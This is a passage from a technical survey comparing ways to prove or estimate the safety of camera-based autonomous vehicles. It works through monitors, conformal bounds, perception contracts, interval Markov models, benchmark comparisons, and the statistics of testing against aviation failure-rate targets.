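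Ferreira and colleagues warn against treating an unfamiliar image as unsafe, because some unfamiliar images cause no error and some familiar ones do. They also note that published evaluations conflict, and that several methods did worse in an independent comparison than in their original papers. Output monitors did well at recognizing new conditions but less well at recognizing errors.

The total variation bound limits every monitor. An alarm is an event, so its probability under the new conditions can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the distance between the two distributions. If each frame's distribution shifts by 0.001, the difference over a run of 90 frames is at most 9 percentage points. This limit applies to a monitor that observes the same quantity whose shift was measured. A monitor of the images may detect a new camera at once even if the estimates have barely moved, but its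 alarm gives little information about safety.

An alarm shows at best that the old bound may no longer apply. It does not provide a new one, so the vehicle still needs an estimate or a safe action that doesn't require one. Ferreira and colleagues note that when an object belongs to an unknown class, the response should not rely on a better prediction, because none of the network's classes is correct. The vehicle can switch to another sensor, hand over to a person or stop, and each option needs its own evidence. The car in the braking benchmark needs about 25 m to stop from 20 m/s at full braking, so an alarm with 20 m left comes too late for it to stop in time.

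Rejecting images also causes a distribution shift. An error bound computed from all images may not hold for those that pass the monitor, which is why the taxiing check needed new confusion matrices. Engineers who add a monitor to a system with a conformal bound have to repeat the calibration with the monitor on, because the monitor also changes which runs continue.

Monitoring a whole fleet can reveal shifts that are too small to notice in one run. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 1.0 to 1.1 percent takes about 160,000 frames in the new conditions, or roughly 1,800 runs of 90 frames, so the vehicles will have completed those runs by the time the monitoring detects the shift. This estimate assumes that the frames are independent and that someone can determine afterwards which of them contained an obstacle.

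## What the combined safety claim covers

A 95 percent figure can be the share of runs that stay safe, the chance that the recorded data were typical, or the share of single frames for which a network's estimate is accurate enough. Comparing such figures requires stating what each claim holds for in every case and what it only averages over.

### Four claims side by side

In the table, P stands for probability, R₀ is the set of starting states that the proof covers, and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings.

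| Evidence | Claim | Holds without exception for | Averages over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator | If every image is some G(x, z) with z in the latent box, every run is safe | Proven starts, and latents in any order | Nothing |
| Perception contract | If N(q(x, e)) lies in M(x) for every x in X and e in E, every run is safe | Starts in R₀, and permitted estimates in any order | Sampled frames, which test the "if" |
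| Counted errors | P over data [ P over runs (safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α | All error rates inside the intervals | The recorded data, and runs from a named start |
| Bound from whole runs | P [ xₖ is in Rₖ for every k up to T ] ≥ 1 − α | Errors within the bound, in any order | The recorded runs, and the new run's start and errors |

The generator claim contains no probability, so it does not estimate how likely the camera is to deliver an image outside the generator's range. Akinwande and colleagues write that such a guarantee holds for the real system to the extent that the model is faithful. The contract claim is also conditional, but testers can check its condition by sampling.

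The safety claim based on counted errors has one probability inside another. In the waypoint test of *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, α is 0.05 and 1 − β is 69 percent for an agent that starts at the origin. This means that the agent's chance of success is at least 69 percent, according to a method that is right in at least 95 percent of data collections. For a new environment, Peper and colleagues replace the outer probability, here 95 percent, with a Bayesian one.

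The symbol α therefore has two meanings in this literature. Geng and colleagues also set α to 0.05, but they use it for the share of runs that may leave the reachable sets. In the nested claim, α is the chance that the intervals are wrong, and β accounts for the risk in each run.

Readers can easily take the conformal claim to mean more than it does. The reachable sets start from all of R₀, but the theorem gives the 95 percent only for a start drawn at random from the source of the recorded runs. In the Mountain Car study, the blur seems to depend on nothing but the car's position. If so, the starting position fixes the whole run, and the 5 percent is simply a set of starting positions, with a total width of about 0.005 out of 0.1. A car placed in that set breaks its error bound every time. The stronger claim would be

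P [ xₖ is in Rₖ for every k up to T, given x₀ ] ≥ 1 − α for every x₀ in R₀,

and it would need either enough runs from every start or an assumption about how errors vary between neighbouring starts.

The proofs with generators, contracts and conformal bounds share one argument. Let B be the event that, at some step of a run, the camera and the network do something that the model does not allow. The proof shows that a run without B is safe, so

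P(unsafe run) ≤ P(B).

Conformal prediction bounds P(B) by α. Testing a contract on individual frames bounds P(B) by the sum of the violation rates over the run. The studies of image generators do not measure P(B). By contrast, an interval Markov model includes crashes among its possible behaviours, and β bounds their probability.

### What every claim takes as given

All four claims assume that the model of the vehicle's physics is right. Akinwande and colleagues' definition allows for disturbances to the motion, but they set these to zero in both case studies. Geng and colleagues' model of a racing car leaves out friction and slipping. Peper and colleagues worked out the Mountain Car's motion by running the simulator for one step from particular states.

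A small error in the physics model can matter as much as an error in perception. If the brakes in the braking benchmark delivered 10 percent less than their nominal 5.40 m/s², a car at 20 m/s would need 27.1 m to stop instead of 25.2 m. That difference spans three cells of the verification grid, so a proof for a cell near the edge of the safe region could be wrong even with perfect vision. *Action-Guided Reachability* is an exception because it includes an unknown brake strength in the braking car's starting set.

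The claims also assume that the network and the controller do not change. If engineers retrain the perception network, they have to repeat the conformance tests and recompute the error counts and conformal bounds, even if the new network does better on every test image. Those results all describe the old network. Engineers also have to rerun any proof that uses an image generator, but they can keep the generator if it learned from the images alone, like the one from Akinwande and colleagues. A contract's correctness proof still holds because it does not involve the network.

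Testing or calibrating an estimate requires the true state for each image. A simulator supplies it exactly, but on a real vehicle a second sensor has to measure it, and that sensor's errors affect the result. The braking and Mountain Car proofs also assume a perfect speedometer and treat the camera as the only source of error.

Finally, every step from the data to a new run assumes that the new images come from the same source as the data. Păsăreanu and colleagues call relaxing this assumption challenging but important.

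### Where the images came from

| Study | System | Source of images | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | Taxiing aircraft | X-Plane 11 | 10,000 images |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Braking car | CARLA | 13,056 frames from 240 runs |
| Cleaveland and colleagues | Braking car | CARLA | 181,000 frames from 500 runs |
| Miao and colleagues | Lane-keeping car | CARLA | 5,000 pairs of state and estimate |
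| Geng and colleagues | Mountain Car | Simulator drawings, blurred | 4,000 runs |
| Peper and colleagues | Mountain Car | Gym drawings, with pixel noise | 100,800 images |
| Hsieh and colleagues | Lane-keeping car | Rendered roads | At least 48,000 images |
| *Refining Perception Contracts* | Landing aircraft | Rendered approach | 40,000 samples |
| *Lyapunov Perception Contracts* | Landing aircraft | Google Earth and rendered images | – |
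| Estornell and colleagues | Double pendulum | Pictures drawn by formula | – |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | Taxiing aircraft | Supplied by Boeing, origin not stated | 11,108 images |
| Sun and colleagues | Landing quadcopter | Real camera | 5,000 samples |

Gym, which Peper and colleagues use, is a collection of small control problems for testing learning programs. Its pictures show a few flat shapes, so they are useful for testing a method but provide little evidence about how it would work with real cameras.

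Only the quadcopter in the last row flew with a real camera, and it located the pad by a printed marker, without a trained perception network. It landed safely in all ten attempts, which shows with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below 26 percent. No study in the table combines a real camera, a trained perception network and a proof about the closed loop.

Akinwande and colleagues cite work in which failures found inside learned world models also occurred on real systems. This evidence supports using such models to search for failures, but it gives less support to proofs, because a proof depends on the model missing no failures.

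### Taxiing by generator and by confusion matrix

Three systems in this literature have, at least in name, been analyzed in more than one way. The results for one of them, a taxiing aircraft, seem to contradict each other. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft never leaves the runway, wherever on it the aircraft starts, if the initial heading error is reasonably small. In the Markov chain that Păsăreanu and colleagues built, an aircraft that starts in the ideal position has a 21 percent probability of leaving the taxiway within 29 moves.

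The two analyses concern different networks, and only the chain describes Boeing's TaxiNet. The analyses also use different limits, 10 m and 8 m from the centreline, and the chain's moves have no stated duration.

The controllers probably explain more of the gap than the networks do. If the network misreads the heading of a centred, straight aircraft by one class, or about 23 degrees, the benchmark's proportional law turns the aircraft about 10 degrees over the next second, and it drifts less than half a metre. In the chain, the same error turns the aircraft 23 degrees and moves it sideways by one position class, or 3.2 m.

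TaxiNet's average errors are 1.185 m in position and 7.86 degrees in heading. If its errors were always this size and in the same direction, the proportional law would hold the aircraft about 5.9 m from the centreline, within the 8 m limit. Real errors are sometimes larger, so this does not prove safety, but it suggests that the 21 percent is due more to the coarse controller than to the camera. A direct comparison would need both methods to use the same network, control law and limits.

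### Braking by generator and by detection intervals

Both analyses of emergency braking use CARLA and describe the car by its distance and speed. Akinwande and colleagues verified or falsified every cell of the grey benchmark. The start that Cleaveland and colleagues tested, 50 m away at 20 m/s, lies inside that grid. For this start, Akinwande and colleagues' method gives a yes or no for the cell, while Cleaveland and colleagues' method gives a range of crash probabilities that contains the 62 to 70 percent estimated from simulation.

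These answers cannot contradict each other because they are about different cars. The benchmark's controller brakes based on an estimated distance, while the other car brakes only when YOLO11 detects the obstacle and must stay more than 5 m from it. The models also account for poor detection differently, since the interval model includes every missed detection in the recorded frames, while the grey generator's narrow latent box leaves out almost all variation between images.

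Both methods use the same state, so one could check the other. For each range of distances, a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of recorded frames outside what the generator allows would give the missing estimate of P(B) for frames. Recordings of whole runs would give P(B) directly.

### Mountain Car by conformal bound and by interval model

Peper and colleagues thank two members of the conformal team for sharing their vision-based Mountain Car, so the two studies are closely related. The closed loops still differ in almost everything else:

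| | Conformal bound | Interval model |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Small network with continuous thrust | Learned policy with three actions |
| Image disturbance | Blur | Pixel noise |
| Start | At rest on the valley floor, from −0.55 to −0.45 | Near the goal, at 0.2 and 0.3, already moving |
| Horizon | 90 steps | 200 steps |
| Reported result | Sets that contain 95% of runs | Reaches the goal with probability at least 99.91% |

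Under Gym's standard constants (engine strength 0.001, gravity 0.0025), the car reaches the goal within four steps from either start even if its engine pushes backwards the whole time. It therefore succeeds whatever the camera shows, so the higher figure does not mean that the interval model gives a stronger guarantee for perception. The missing 0.09 percent comes from looseness in the model.

Starting on the valley floor is a real test because the car has to change direction at the right moments. Geng and colleagues analyzed that case, but they report the widths of the reachable sets, not a success probability. A fair comparison would apply the interval model to their controller with the same starting range and blurred images. Blur would be a hard case for the interval model because it draws a new error at every step, while in the real loop the same error recurs whenever the car returns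 to the same place.

### What reachability adds to counting

Engineers who have enough recorded runs for a conformal bound can also count failures directly. If 2,000 independent runs are all safe, the failure rate under the same conditions is below 0.15 percent with 95 percent confidence, since 0.9985²⁰⁰⁰ is about 5 percent. A conformal proof at the usual setting allows 5 percent of runs to leave the reachable sets, about 33 times that bound.

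Lowering α does not give the hybrid method an advantage over the count. The strictest error bound that 2,000 runs support is the largest error in any of them, and with 95 percent confidence, fewer than 0.15 percent of future runs exceed it. If the reachability computation succeeds with this bound, the failure rate is therefore below 0.15 percent, the same limit the count gave. If it does not succeed, the engineer can rely only on the count.

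The difference was large in Peper and colleagues' tests. In each of four unchanged environments, the agent succeeded in all 1,000 runs, which gives a 99 percent confidence interval for the success rate of 99.47 to 100 percent. They compare this with the interval model's range of 58.37 to 100 percent, which is much wider even though the model is based on 115,200 readings. In Cleaveland and colleagues' CARLA test, too, the model's range was at least as wide as the interval calculated by counting outcomes.

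Also, counting safe runs requires only knowing whether each run was safe. It doesn't need a model of the physics or the true state at every step. Computing the Mountain Car's reachable sets took up to 283 hours.

Geng and colleagues favor combined methods. They argue that purely statistical methods are too conservative because they ignore what engineers know about the dynamics. They also want a sequence of reachable sets in addition to a failure rate. The sequence shows where the vehicle can be at each moment, which they consider useful for monitoring during operation and for planning motion around other agents.

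*Bridging Dimensions* supports the first reason, since its best combined method proved safety for more of the safe cells than conformal prediction alone on all three of its control problems. Counting failures is a harder baseline to beat, though. The study sampled 60 runs per region, and if all 60 are safe, the count alone shows a failure rate below 4.9 percent with 95 percent confidence, which is roughly the level the combined method is designed to reach.

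A better reason to use a perception model is that engineers can predict failures before the vehicle fails. Cleaveland and colleagues collected images at a constant 6 m/s and used them to predict the crash rate of a car braking from 20 m/s. This works as long as speed does not change the images much. Engineers who only count crashes have to run the complete braking system and crash real or simulated cars.

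The combined methods also show where a system is weak. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that TaxiNet estimates position most accurately on the centreline, which they attribute to training data that consisted mostly of centreline images. It is also more accurate on left headings than right ones, perhaps because of the camera's position. Both findings, which a count of safe runs would not reveal, suggest which images to collect next.

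With seven regions, 95.2 percent of the 2,000 Mountain Car test runs stayed within their error bounds, so about 96 did not. Geng and colleagues do not report how many of those left the reachable sets or how many missed the goal. These counts would show how often runs that break an error bound also fail.

If the loop remains provably safe with errors three times larger than any in the 2,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably far below 0.15 percent. But estimating how far below requires an assumption about how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

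A small test set can support a very small failure probability if misses are assumed to be independent. If 300 independent images contain no miss, the miss rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, so the probability of three independent misses in a row is at most one in a million. Showing this directly would take about 3 million runs without a failure. The reduction in data comes entirely from the independence assumption, which fails when one lasting condition causes the misses.

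### From one run to years of service

A budget of 5 percent per run allows about 50 broken bounds in 1,000 runs. A broken bound need not lead to a crash, as the simulated landings in *Refining Perception Contracts* showed, but the theorem does not limit how many of those 50 runs crash.

Risk also accumulates over a vehicle's life. If each run fails independently with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.15 percent, this is 78 percent after 1,000 runs, and an aircraft that taxis ten times a day would have about 5.5 failures a year on average. If p is one in a million, the probability of any failure in 100,000 runs is 9.5 percent.

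Showing a failure rate of one in a million by counting takes about 3 million failure-free runs. At 16 seconds per taxiing run, that is 555 days of driving. A thousand simulators working in parallel at normal speed could finish in 13 hours, but testing on a real taxiway would be extremely slow, and the weather, markings and software would all have to stay the same throughout.

Aviation authorities set much stricter targets. In Advisory Circular 25.1309, the US Federal Aviation Administration expects catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and major failures no more than about once in 100,000. Drifting off a taxiway at 5 m/s would probably fall into one of the milder classes. The limit of 0.15 percent per 16-second run amounts to about one failure every three hours of taxiing, roughly 34,000 times the target rate for major failures.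 Showing through testing alone that a system meets the target for major failures would take roughly 300,000 hours without a failure, and the catastrophic target would take 3 billion.

These targets apply to the failure of a whole function, so a camera does not have to meet them alone. If a pilot or a second sensor catches 999 of every 1,000 camera errors, the camera can fail a thousand times as often and the function will still meet its target. This holds only if the backup fails independently of the camera, which may not be true in fog, since fog can blind both the camera and the pilot.
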